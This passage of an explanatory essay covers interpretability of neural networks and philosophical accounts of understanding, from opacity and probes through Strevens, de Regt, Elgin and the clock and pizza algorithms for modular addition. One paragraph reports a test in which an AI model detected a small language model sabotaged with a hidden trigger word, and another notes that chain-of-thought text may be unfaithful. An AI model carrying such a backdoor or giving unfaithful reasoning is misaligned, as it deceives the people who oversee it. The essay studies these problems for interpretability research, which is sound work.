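# What it means to understand an AI system, and whether human understanding should be the goal of interpretability

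## Why is having every number in a neural network not enough to understand it?

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain how trained AI systems work. Most current systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the network does well on a large set of examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, notes that developers design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

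The builders of a neural network can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again as often as they like, but they usually still cannot explain how it does its task. Engineers and philosophers of science disagree about what would count as an explanation and whether people must be able to follow it.

### How training fixes the weights

A small case helps. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, describe a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers. These pass through two layers of 32 simple units, called neurons, to ten outputs, one for each digit. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a factor of its own, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ that acts roughly as a threshold:

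output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The factors w are the weights. This network has 784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 of them, which is tiny by today's standards.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out how training chooses the values. The weights start at some initial setting. The network then processes examples whose right answers the programmers know, and a loss function measures how far off it was, for instance by the squared difference between its output and the right answer. For every weight, the training program works out how the average loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

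new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. The programmers then test the network on examples left out of training. After training on 60,000 images, the digit network gets 96.7% of 10,000 new ones right.

Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. For some purposes the code is surely the thing to understand, since the code and the data explain how the network came to perform well. But the same code, started from other weights or trained on other examples, can produce a network that works differently, so knowing the code is not enough to tell which method a particular network uses. Stein and Raidl add that the training process is itself poorly understood. Small differences in the starting weights can grow,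 each step depends on the results of earlier steps, and the path depends on the data. Researchers with full access to a training run are still surprised by events such as "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after memorising its training examples.

### Activations, features and circuits

The weights stay the same from one image to the next, but the intermediate numbers that the neurons produce, called activations, change. Anyone who has the weights and an image can calculate every activation.

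Explanations need larger units than individual numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally and uses, such as "this text is in French" or, in an image, a vertical edge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word can confuse newcomers, because some researchers use it for the property in the world and others for the pattern of activation that represents it. A circuit is a group of connected components that carry out an identifiable step, such as combining several edges into a curve. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such internal causes of behaviour.

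*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells out the assumptions behind that search: activations encode features, successive layers combine the features in circuits, and the circuits together make up algorithms that people can, at some level, understand. The last assumption is a hope, since nothing in gradient descent guarantees that trained networks will turn out this way. Even the obvious approach of assigning one feature to each neuron fails, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

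### What a complete record leaves out

Suppose someone worked through the digit network's calculations by hand for one image. At ten seconds per multiplication, this would take about two working weeks. They would have seen every step and would know that the output was "3", but they would have learned little about what makes the network classify an image as a 3.

The physicist Steven Weinberg made a similar point about a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule would produce a huge amount of output, in which it would be hard to find the properties of interest, such as turbulence or temperature. Humphreys (2008) quotes this passage in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* when defining opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether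 the result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Opacity therefore depends on who is trying to understand the process. A process may be opaque to a student but clear to their teacher, and one that is opaque to every human might be clear to another kind of agent.

Humphreys attributed the problem to computations too fast and too complex for people to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed cannot be the reason, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet anyone can inspect it afterwards. Size is a better explanation, since checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. But even someone who finished might not see how the steps work together to produce the result.

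Creel therefore separates three kinds of knowledge that a person can have or lack independently. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Cosmologists lacked it when unnoticed coding errors made two standard software packages disagree. Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. A person would need it to discover, for example, that a cosmic ray had flipped a bit in the detector of a balloon-borne telescope.

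In a small neural network, a researcher can trace each neuron's response and so, in a sense, knows how the calculation runs. But the researcher still lacks functional transparency. Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that the network learns. The short training program reveals only the learning algorithm.

Researchers hope to find a description of a network that is much shorter than the full record of its numbers. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discusses what it would still take to understand an artificial network after learning every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole history of training. One simulated network in the paper has 5,000 neurons, but its connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers can describe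 the activity of all 5,000. That network is linear and far simpler than anything in commercial use. Much of the field's research tries to find out whether large trained networks also have such short descriptions.

### Reading the weights directly

In November 2026, Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London published a fairly direct test of what you can learn from the numbers alone. They followed up on an MIT report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, could both write and read the weights of small networks.

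Astra wrote a network that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues then asked two AI models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to turn the network back into ordinary code. The models could analyse the weights but were told not to run the network. Both models' programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network's method is easy to state and doesn't involve the bricks. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

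Astra recovered much less from trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they had set up themselves and gave Astra the weights as text, without tools. Astra recovered the layout of the board in every run. For a game of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game each time, but it wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. In another game, it never identified that a spaceship was firing the hazards the player had to dodge. The layout is easy to recover because a weight attached to a square that is never occupied gets no updates and stays small. A person can see the same pattern in a simple heatmap of the first layer.

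The number of weights cannot be the only obstacle to understanding a network. A network of about twenty thousand weights was readable when its author had planned a job for each unit, while networks of similar size were mostly unreadable when training had set the weights. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed (rewriting a network as code versus describing a game), and the work was a three-day sprint with few runs per condition.

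*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports a replication in which Claude named three of four Atari games from the weights. Claude used the weights to find which inputs the network depends on, but it relied on memory for what those inputs mean in a given Atari game. Weights can also support good predictions without any account of a mechanism. *Weight Oracles* (2026) cites work that predicted how well trained networks perform from simple statistics of their weights, with a fit of R² ≥ 0.98 (1 would be perfect). When Goworek and colleagues showed Astra two small language models, one of them sabotaged throughout its training, Astra identified the sabotaged one in all ten runs but never found the word that triggered the bad behaviour.

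### The main tools

Few researchers work from the weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that the established methods of mechanistic interpretability need a running network and its activations, or other access to its internal states. Other tools need only the network's inputs and outputs.

Post-hoc explanations are of this latter kind. A program called LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a complicated one around a single decision and reports the few factors that mattered most there. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that such methods study the relation between input and output without explaining how the model works, and report worries that the explanations can mislead.

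A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether they contain particular information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is there but not that the network uses it, since a probe detects only correlations.

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a network without the researcher having to name a concept beforehand. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features at a time. On a large language model, this produces millions of features. They come without descriptions, so a person or another AI model has to look at what activates each feature and label it.

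In steering, a researcher intervenes on a model by adding a vector to its activations, or subtracting one, and observes how its behaviour changes. If strengthening a supposed "French" feature makes the model switch to French, that is better evidence that the feature has a causal role than any correlation.

Language models can also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Reading it takes no technical skill, but the network produced this text too, and it may not be faithful, meaning it may not match the process behind the answer. It is also sometimes unavailable. OpenAI hides Astra's reasoning, so Goworek and colleagues had to rely on the design notes that accompanied its networks.

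All these tools have produced results. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the central open question is whether methods that work on narrow behaviours and smaller systems will also work on the largest models.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A biologist with a network that predicts the shapes of proteins may care much more about proteins than about the network. Sharkey and colleagues hope that studying a network can also reveal something new about the world, because a network that outperforms every tool people have designed presumably represents something they do not yet know.

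Understanding a model is different from understanding the subject it was trained on. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call grasping a model's structure "interpretability" and connecting it with existing scientific knowledge "explainability". They argue that explainability first requires some interpretability. The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks less knowledge of the model can be enough. In an example that Beisbart and Räz discuss, she argues that doctors can learn about melanoma, a skin cancer, from a network that detects it, even if they know little about the network's inner workings. This works provided there is good evidence linking what the network picks up on to the disease. From here on, "explanation" mainly means explanation of the model.

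### Three senses of "matching human understanding"

The demand that AI should match human understanding can mean three different things.

Understanding a network can mean having an explanation that people can follow. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. Researchers later worked out that it used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. A reader who knows the mathematics can follow their account, although few people would add that way themselves.

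It can also mean that the explanation should match how people would reason. For a medical diagnosis system, LIME may list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the reasons for diagnosing flu, and a doctor could have given the same reasons. But as Creel describes it, the system combines hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and never produces a short list of symptoms. The list is plausible and accurately summarizes how the system behaves in similar cases, but it doesn't describe how the system decides.

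The demand can also be that the machine itself work with human concepts. Researchers at Google generated images to show the features one of their networks used to recognize dumbbells, and the pictures included arms lifting the weights. They considered this a mistake caused by the training photographs. Creel is less sure it was a mistake, because people make dumbbells to lift them.

A result that meets one of these demands may fail another. People can follow the wave-based addition, for example, but it is not how they would reason. Evidence that doctors like a list of symptoms therefore has little bearing on whether a network shares their concepts.

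What counts as understanding a network is a separate question from whether human understanding is worth aiming at. On the first question, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) makes translation into "human-understandable algorithms" part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it, and philosophers have proposed other accounts. The answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. Someone could believe that understanding a network requires a person to grasp its mechanism, yet prefer to spend the money on testing. Someone else could accept a looser standard but insist that hospitals and courts use only systems that meet it.

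## What do philosophers mean by understanding?

The network that GPT-6 Astra wrote to play Breakout is about as easy to understand as neural networks get. It predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Philosophers of science would still disagree about how to check whether a person understands it. Some would ask whether the person has grasped a correct explanation of the network's moves. Others would ask what the person can do, for example whether they can predict the moves without working through the arithmetic, or reproduce them from a short description.

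One person could easily pass all of these tests for Breakout. With a large language model, a researcher can pass some tests and fail others, because existing accounts of how such models work are partial and simplified. The philosophers who proposed the tests mostly had physics, mathematics and everyday life in mind, so applying them to neural networks takes some extrapolation.

### Grasping a correct explanation

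Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view, that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it.

Strevens takes an explanation to be a set of statements with a certain structure, but philosophers disagree about what that structure is. Carl Hempel held that the statements form a deductive argument with at least one law of nature among its premises. In causal accounts, including Strevens's own, the statements describe the causes that made a difference to the outcome. In a related account, they describe what would change if someone intervened. To grasp an explanation, a person has to grasp both that its statements are true and how they fit together.

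Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that each part of it is true. Suppose a student knows Newton's laws, and knows from a reliable teacher that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. If we pretend that Newton was exactly right, the student knows every part of a correct explanation of Kepler's laws. But a student who can't see how the derivation goes doesn't understand why Kepler's laws hold. In 2013 Strevens had no theory of what else grasping requires, and he called the question perhaps the deepest in all philosophy. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes that, roughly, a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it.

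Grasping a fact in Strevens's later sense requires more than reading a correct description of it. Someone who reads in a source they trust that four neurons predict where the ball will land knows something true about how the network works. To grasp it, they would presumably also need to recognise such a neuron when shown its activations over a few games.

Kareem Khalifa holds a similar view but treats understanding as a kind of knowledge, with no further act of grasping. Knowledge needs good grounds, so he would want to see a researcher's evidence as well as their explanation. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) discusses an example from Alison Hills that suggests understanding doesn't require knowledge. A student learns from a book why Napoleon was a great general. Her usually reliable history teacher then tells her that he wasn't one, and she ignores the teacher. Hills thinks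 the student still understands why Napoleon was great, although she arguably no longer knows it. On Khalifa's analysis, she has only a minimal and somewhat misguided understanding. A researcher who has the right account of a circuit but has ignored a failed replication would be in much the same position.

Strevens also requires the explanation to be correct. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may have mastered every detail of this story and feel strongly that they understand the canyon's formation, but they don't, because the story is false.

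Peter Lipton gives a harder case. Two boxers, Wilson and Malloy, agree that Malloy, a much better fighter, will deliberately lose in the tenth round. But in the fifth round Wilson knocks him out with a lucky punch. Lipton thinks that a spectator who knows only about the fix can understand why Wilson won. Strevens disagrees, because the fix didn't cause the win. An explanation of an AI system can correctly predict an answer and still go wrong in the same way, by citing something that would have been enough to produce the answer but played no part in producing it.

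Strevens distinguishes understanding why something happens from understanding a theory, which means being able to use the theory to explain things, or at least to follow such explanations. Historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but the chemists who believed this false theory didn't understand combustion. Likewise, a researcher might be able to use a proposed circuit to explain hundreds of a network's outputs, but if the network doesn't contain that circuit, the researcher understands the proposal and not the network.

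### Do networks already have explanations?

If understanding requires both an explanation and a grasp of it, people might lack either one for neural networks. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that the explanations already exist. It claims that four established accounts of scientific explanation apply to networks just as they do to anything else in science: Hempel's deductive account, his statistical version, a causal account, and a "new mechanist" account, which explains something by the parts and activities that regularly produce it, as in a textbook diagram of how cells make proteins.

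Their main argument is that making an explanation more complicated doesn't stop it being an explanation. Suppose that an observation x follows from a law L together with some facts E. Now replace L with a long list of smaller laws that jointly entail it:

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) + E, therefore x

The argument is now longer and harder to follow, but its premises still entail x, so by Hempel's standard it explains x as much as before. By the same reasoning, two weeks of multiplying by hand would presumably explain why the digit network answered "3", even though the explanation would be too long for anyone to take in.

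Erasmus and colleagues define interpreting an explanation as producing another one from it that is easier to understand. An interpretation can cover all or part of the original explanation, apply globally or locally, and preserve the original's structure or only approximate it. They also argue that if there is a trade-off as AI systems become more accurate, people lose understanding, whereas many believe that the systems become less explainable.

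Beisbart and Räz find this distinction rather stipulative. Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if every model were already explainable. They also usually start with a model they want to understand, not an explanation they want to simplify.

Much of this dispute is about words, since everyone agrees that the full calculation is available and that no one can take it in. But it also matters whether the full calculation counts as an explanation. On Strevens's causal account, an explanation has to identify what made a difference, and a list of every multiplication doesn't separate the ones that mattered from the ones that didn't. Interpretability would then include finding an explanation, not only shortening one we already have.

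According to Erasmus and colleagues, Andrés Páez (2019) holds that traditional explanations are impossible for opaque systems. He recommends aiming for understanding instead, using simpler models that show how a network functions and post-hoc methods for its individual decisions. He also holds that understanding depends on the audience, so an account that helps an engineer may not help a patient.

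Beisbart and Räz similarly suggest that interpretability is about "objectual" understanding, which means understanding a thing or a subject as a whole. A person with this kind of understanding can answer several sorts of question about a network, including why it did what it did.

### Being able to use a theory

The audience matters even more in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2005), where a theory's intelligibility depends on the people using it and can change over time. In Henk de Regt's later book, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations.

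For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of tiny moving particles can see without an equation that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside, because the particles will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who can only put numbers into a formula may get a more exact answer, but they can't tell before calculating it whether the pressure will rise or fall.

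The criterion gives one way for a theory to be intelligible, and de Regt allows others. Scientists have found theories easier to use because they could visualise them, or because the theories described causes or mechanisms or unified many facts. De Regt examines nearly three centuries of physics and finds that each of these qualities helped in some periods but not others.

For de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent. The definition doesn't mention truth, and de Regt (2015) says explicitly that the crucial condition is that the theory be intelligible, not that it be true. He considers understanding a skill rather than a kind of knowledge.

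On this account, a person who understands the Breakout network should be able to predict some of its behaviour roughly. For example, they should know that the paddle will move the same way for the same ball however the bricks are arranged, because the network ignores the bricks. Someone who has only the weights would have to run the network to find out.

Strevens thinks that de Regt and Dieks ask for too much if they want people to be able to construct explanations. Plenty of people understand the tides but couldn't construct an explanation of them from the theory of gravity. He grants that being able to do so is strong evidence of understanding. His own view already includes a weaker requirement, that a person be able to see how the phenomenon follows from the explanation. In practice, the two sides could test a researcher's understanding in the same way, but they would disagree about whether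 someone who passed using a false theory understood the phenomenon.

De Regt's standard may also be too weak. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that "just-so stories", made up after the fact to fit whatever happened, can be intelligible, consistent and in line with the observations. De Regt excludes intelligent design because its principles can't be used to build specific explanations that fit the facts. But he accepts psychology and sociology, whose principles are also loose, and the reviewer doubts that they do much better. Interpretability may be in a similar position to psychology. Its researchers share some working ideas, such as features and circuits, but have no settled theory of large networks from which to derive an explanation. An explanation that fits the examples they have looked at isn't worth much until they test it on others where it could fail.

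The demand for intelligibility rests, as Beisbart and Räz describe it, on the idea that a model we don't understand can't help us understand the world. A network might help doctors identify cancerous tumours without improving anyone's understanding of tumours. Emily Sullivan has objected that scientists can safely leave some steps unexamined. If a program needs to calculate a factorial (5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120), scientists don't need to know how the code does it, because they know what task it performs. Her argument applies less well to the inside of a trained network, where finding out what task a component performs is usually the hard part.

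### Having a compact description

Daniel Wilkenfeld noticed that just before a logic exam, his students could probably recite more facts about logic than he could. They might have memorised a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he had never learned by heart, but only he could rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding something means having a small core of information about it and being able to generate the rest. On his account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter but still accurate description.

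He borrows a measure of length from the theory of statistical learning, called minimum description length. You add up two things:

total length = length of the rule + length of the data, given the rule

If a million digits alternate between 0 and 1, the rule "alternate, starting with 0" can replace the whole list, with no exceptions to record. A rule that is too simple leaves a long list of exceptions, and one that is too elaborate is itself long, often because it includes accidents in the data as if they were part of the pattern.

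Someone who memorised a table of the Breakout network's moves in the 49,189 positions that researchers tested could predict every one of those moves. But they would be like a fellow student of Wilkenfeld's who learned an entire proof by heart and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. Someone who knows that the network moves the paddle to where the ball will land has far less to remember, and can also predict moves in positions that aren't in the table.

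A zip file also stores a lot of information in a small space, but we wouldn't say that someone who owns one understands its contents. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, a forum post about neural networks, provides one reason. A computer has to process the whole zip file in sequence to recover any one piece of information, while people who understand something can answer a specific question without going over everything they know. Wilkenfeld's account provides a second reason, since it requires a short description that a person can use. Recording that a proof contains a run of similar symbols helps a computer save space, but it wouldn't help a person rebuild the proof.

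A zip file of the digit network's weights fails on both counts. Nobody could look at the compressed data and say whether the network tends to confuse 3s with 8s, and unpacking the file would only return the 26,432 numbers the researcher started with. A program that answers questions about the network at the press of a button wouldn't help much either. Wilkenfeld says that people who know only which button to push don't understand much, because the program is producing the answers.

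The shortest description isn't always the best one for people. A single connective, the Sheffer stroke, can replace "and", "or" and "not" throughout elementary logic. This makes the system more unified but much harder to understand, and most people could only learn its proofs by rote. An interpretability method that looked for the shortest description in bits could run into the same problem. Wilkenfeld accepts that his account depends on the limits of human minds, since he takes understanding to be something that people have.

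He disagrees with Strevens about the role of causes. He thinks a person can understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand largely by grasping one of its effects, that it started the First World War. On his account, a reliable summary of what a network does can therefore give some understanding of it without mentioning neurons. For Strevens, someone with only the summary does not yet understand *why* the network behaves that way.

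### Must an account be true?

All accounts of a large network that are simple enough for a person to grasp will leave things out, and many will contain statements that are strictly false. Strevens holds that understanding requires a correct account, but de Regt doesn't. Wilkenfeld includes accuracy in his definition of understanding but says he could drop it if the arguments against it turned out to be good.

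The best-known arguments come from Catherine Elgin, who rejects a view she calls veritism. Nawar (2021) breaks veritism into two claims: that a state such as knowledge or true belief is the fundamental value in inquiry, and that belief aims at truth. Elgin points out that scientists rely on idealisations, which are assumptions they know to be false and don't plan to replace.

The ideal gas is the standard example. In the model, the molecules are points that take up no space and exert no forces on one another at a distance. From these assumptions physicists derive the ideal gas law,

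pV = nRT

where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. At a fixed temperature the right-hand side stays the same, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. This is Boyle's law, and many real gases come close to obeying it. But no real gas consists of such molecules. In fact, if its molecules never interacted at all, a gas couldn't settle into the steady state in which it has a definite pressure and temperature.

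Elgin calls assumptions like these "felicitous falsehoods" because they bring out features that the model shares with real gases and that would otherwise be hard to see. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* argues that the regularities are real, but that many of them show up only under idealising assumptions. On this view, scientists would understand less without these falsehoods.

Her critics reply that the core of the account must still be true. The simplest version of this reply is that physicists believe only that many gases behave approximately like an ideal gas under ordinary conditions, which is true.

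In his more ambitious version, Strevens distinguishes what a model literally states from its explanatory content, which is what must be true for the model to explain anything. When physicists set the long-range forces to zero to explain Boyle's law, the explanatory content is that these forces *make no difference* to whether the law approximately holds. When biologists assume an infinite population, the explanatory content is that population size made no difference to, say, the spread of a trait. When economists assume perfectly rational people, it is that people's irrationality made no difference to the outcome, which Strevens remarks is often far from obvious.

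I think Strevens has the stronger argument about the ideal gas, because he can say when the idealisation would be bad. He can also explain why physicists apply models that seem to contradict each other to the same gas. The van der Waals equation includes forces that the ideal gas law leaves out, but on his reading the two are consistent, since those forces can matter to one question about the gas and not to another. Elgin could still say that nobody would have noticed the regularity without the false model. That may well be true, but it concerns how people come to understand gases, and is compatible with Strevens's view of what they then understand.

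The disagreement matters more when a theory may have no true core. Wilkenfeld notes that de Regt and Victor Gijsbers credit the phlogiston chemists with understanding combustion, but Strevens doesn't. If de Regt and Gijsbers are right, a researcher could understand a network through a wrong theory of it, as long as the theory is useful enough.

### A line in place of a curve

Post-hoc explanations of AI models, such as LIME's, are nearly always simpler than the models. Will Fleisher (2022) defends simplified explanations as idealisations, which would make them similar to the ideal gas model in physics. Emily Sullivan (2024) asks what separates an idealisation from a deceptive explanation.

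An example from algebra helps with her question. Suppose a model takes a number x and outputs x squared, and someone explains it with the straight line 6x − 9. The line touches the graph of x squared at x = 3.

| x | The model: x² | The explanation: 6x − 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −9 | 9 |
| −3 | 9 | −27 | 36 |

The difference follows a simple rule:

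x² − (6x − 9) = x² − 6x + 9 = (x − 3)²

The error is the square of the distance from 3, so within 0.1 of 3 the line is never off by more than 0.01. At −3, the line gives a negative number, although a square can't be negative. It also gets the direction wrong there, since a small increase in x raises the line but lowers the curve.

Someone who uses the line doesn't understand the curve if they think the model just computes 6x − 9. They will answer well for numbers near 3, but they can't tell from their explanation when it will stop working.

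Someone who also knows where the line works is much better off, because they correctly believe that within 0.1 of 3 the output is within 0.01 of 6x − 9. Strevens mentions a simple kind of idealisation that fits this case, in which "all Fs are G" really means "in conditions C, all Fs are G". This person can also foresee, without calculating, that near 3 a small change in x changes the output by about six times as much. I would say they understand how the curve behaves near 3, but they don't yet understand the curve, because they couldn't tell you that its output is never negative or that 3 and −3 give the same result. They also can't say why the number is six, because they would need to know that the slope of x² at any point is 2x.

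How much this matters depends on the question. When x goes from 3 to 3.1, the output rises by 0.61, and the line accounts for 0.60 of that, so an explanation of the rise can fairly leave out the bend in the curve. But the bend is the whole answer to why 3 and −3 give the same output, so an explanation of that has to include it.

On Wilkenfeld's account, the person who knows the rule "multiply x by itself" understands the curve best, since the rule is short and gives every value. He uses a similar example, with 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A straight line misses the pattern, while a degree-ten polynomial fits both the pattern and the random scatter. He concedes that the degree-ten curve gives more understanding to someone who cares only about those 22 points. The quadratic is better because it will also fit new data. This is a good reason to be careful with explanations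 of a network that have been checked only on the inputs used to build them.

In Erasmus and colleagues' terms, the line and LIME's output are both local and approximate interpretations. But a real model has hundreds of inputs or more, and users of LIME, unlike users of the line, have no formula for the error. If they had a simple formula for the whole model, they wouldn't need LIME. They have to try the explanation on other cases to find out where it stops working.

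This suggests an answer to Sullivan's question, at least on Strevens's view of idealisation. A simplified explanation is a fair idealisation if what it leaves out makes no difference to the question at hand, and if its users know roughly where it stops applying. It is deceptive if it leads people to believe these conditions hold when they don't. For example, LIME's list of reasons for diagnosing flu, "sneeze, headache, no fatigue", read as an idealisation, implies that the many other factors the system combines made no difference to this diagnosis. Each of them may well be negligible, but together they could have changed the result. If they did, a doctor who relies on the list is in the same position as the spectator who knew about the fix and missed the punch.

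## Is there one correct account of how a network works?

Researchers now use Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's (2020) distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the output. If a program diagnoses flu and gives "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the reason, a doctor may find this convincing even if the program reached the diagnosis in some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people can't see the process and will end up judging how plausible the explanation sounds.

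An explanation can be faithful only if there is something for it to match. Results published since 2025 have made it harder to defend the assumption, held by many researchers, that each network does its task by one method that careful work will uncover.

### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that does well on new examples already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. Training data reflect regularities in the world, and a network can only succeed on unseen data by learning some of them. Learning them leaves structure inside the network. They call the ideal account of that structure the network's "ur-explanation", and they think the task of mechanistic interpretability is to extract it.

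Two programs can give the same outputs and reach them differently, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than matching outputs. An explanation E is *explanatorily faithful* to a model M, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that at every layer i

values that E gives for layer i ≈ activations of M at layer i

For the Breakout network, the rule "move the paddle to where the ball will land" is behaviourally faithful, because it predicts the network's moves. To be explanatorily faithful, it would also have to state correctly what the first layer computes, which is the ball's direction and the column where it will land.

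Explanations can meet this definition to different degrees, but it doesn't specify how to measure closeness. A complete record of the calculation always meets it fully. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and don't consider it a good one, because it is neither short nor illuminating. They describe what they want instead using three levels of analysis that David Marr, who studied vision, set out in 1982.

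Marr's *computational* level covers what a system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A pocket calculator adds (computational), works through binary digits from right to left and carries ones (algorithmic), and uses transistors to do this (implementation). A mechanical adding machine also adds, but with decimal digits and gears. For neural networks, researchers already know the implementation level, which consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips. The explanations they lack are mostly at the algorithmic level, which is also the level where explanatory faithfulness applies.

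Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has only one ur-explanation. They rely on the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories were far from true. They argue that a network that predicts the world well probably represents real features of the world, and likewise that an explanation that predicts the network's activations well, layer after layer, probably resembles the ur-explanation. This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation describes something real, but a weaker reason to think there is only one, because two different explanations might both predict the activations well, and the argument would then support both.

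### Adding on a clock face

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite one explanation that they think meets their standard, the 2023 account of modular addition by Neel Nanda and colleagues. Nanda's group trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37.

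The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. It does this several times over, at different frequencies. At frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113, so at k = 1 the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle once, and at k = 40 they go round 40 times. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = sum over a few k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

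A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For the right answer c, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every term equals 1. The trained network uses about five frequencies, but two are enough to illustrate the method for a = 100 and b = 50.

| Candidate c | Term for k = 1 | Term for k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 38 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
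| 85 | −0.89 | 0.998 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.91 |

At frequency k = 1, the number 38 scores almost as high as 37. At k = 40, the number 38 scores much lower than 37, but 85 scores almost as high. Only 37 gets the maximum score at both frequencies. The number 40 still scores close to 37 across the two, and adding more frequencies widens the gap.

To get the angle for a + b, the network doesn't need to add a and b as ordinary numbers. It has the sine and cosine of each angle, and it can combine them by multiplication:

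cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and activations. When they removed the frequencies they had identified, the network could no longer do the task. Few explanations in the field have had such detailed support.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that other networks do the same task differently. They called the method above the "clock". The second method appeared in transformers whose attention, the part that decides how much each position draws on the others, they had fixed in advance. Such a network averages the positions of a and b on the circle, which gives the point halfway between them:

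(cos x + cos y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) × cos((x + y)/2)

The sine works in the same way. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the network can determine the sum from the line. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b, so a "pizza" network multiplies each term of the score by |cos(πk(a − b)/113)|. For 100 and 50, this factor is 0.18 at k = 1, because the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, and 0.59 at k = 40. Unlike a clock network, a pizza network is therefore less certain about some pairs than others.

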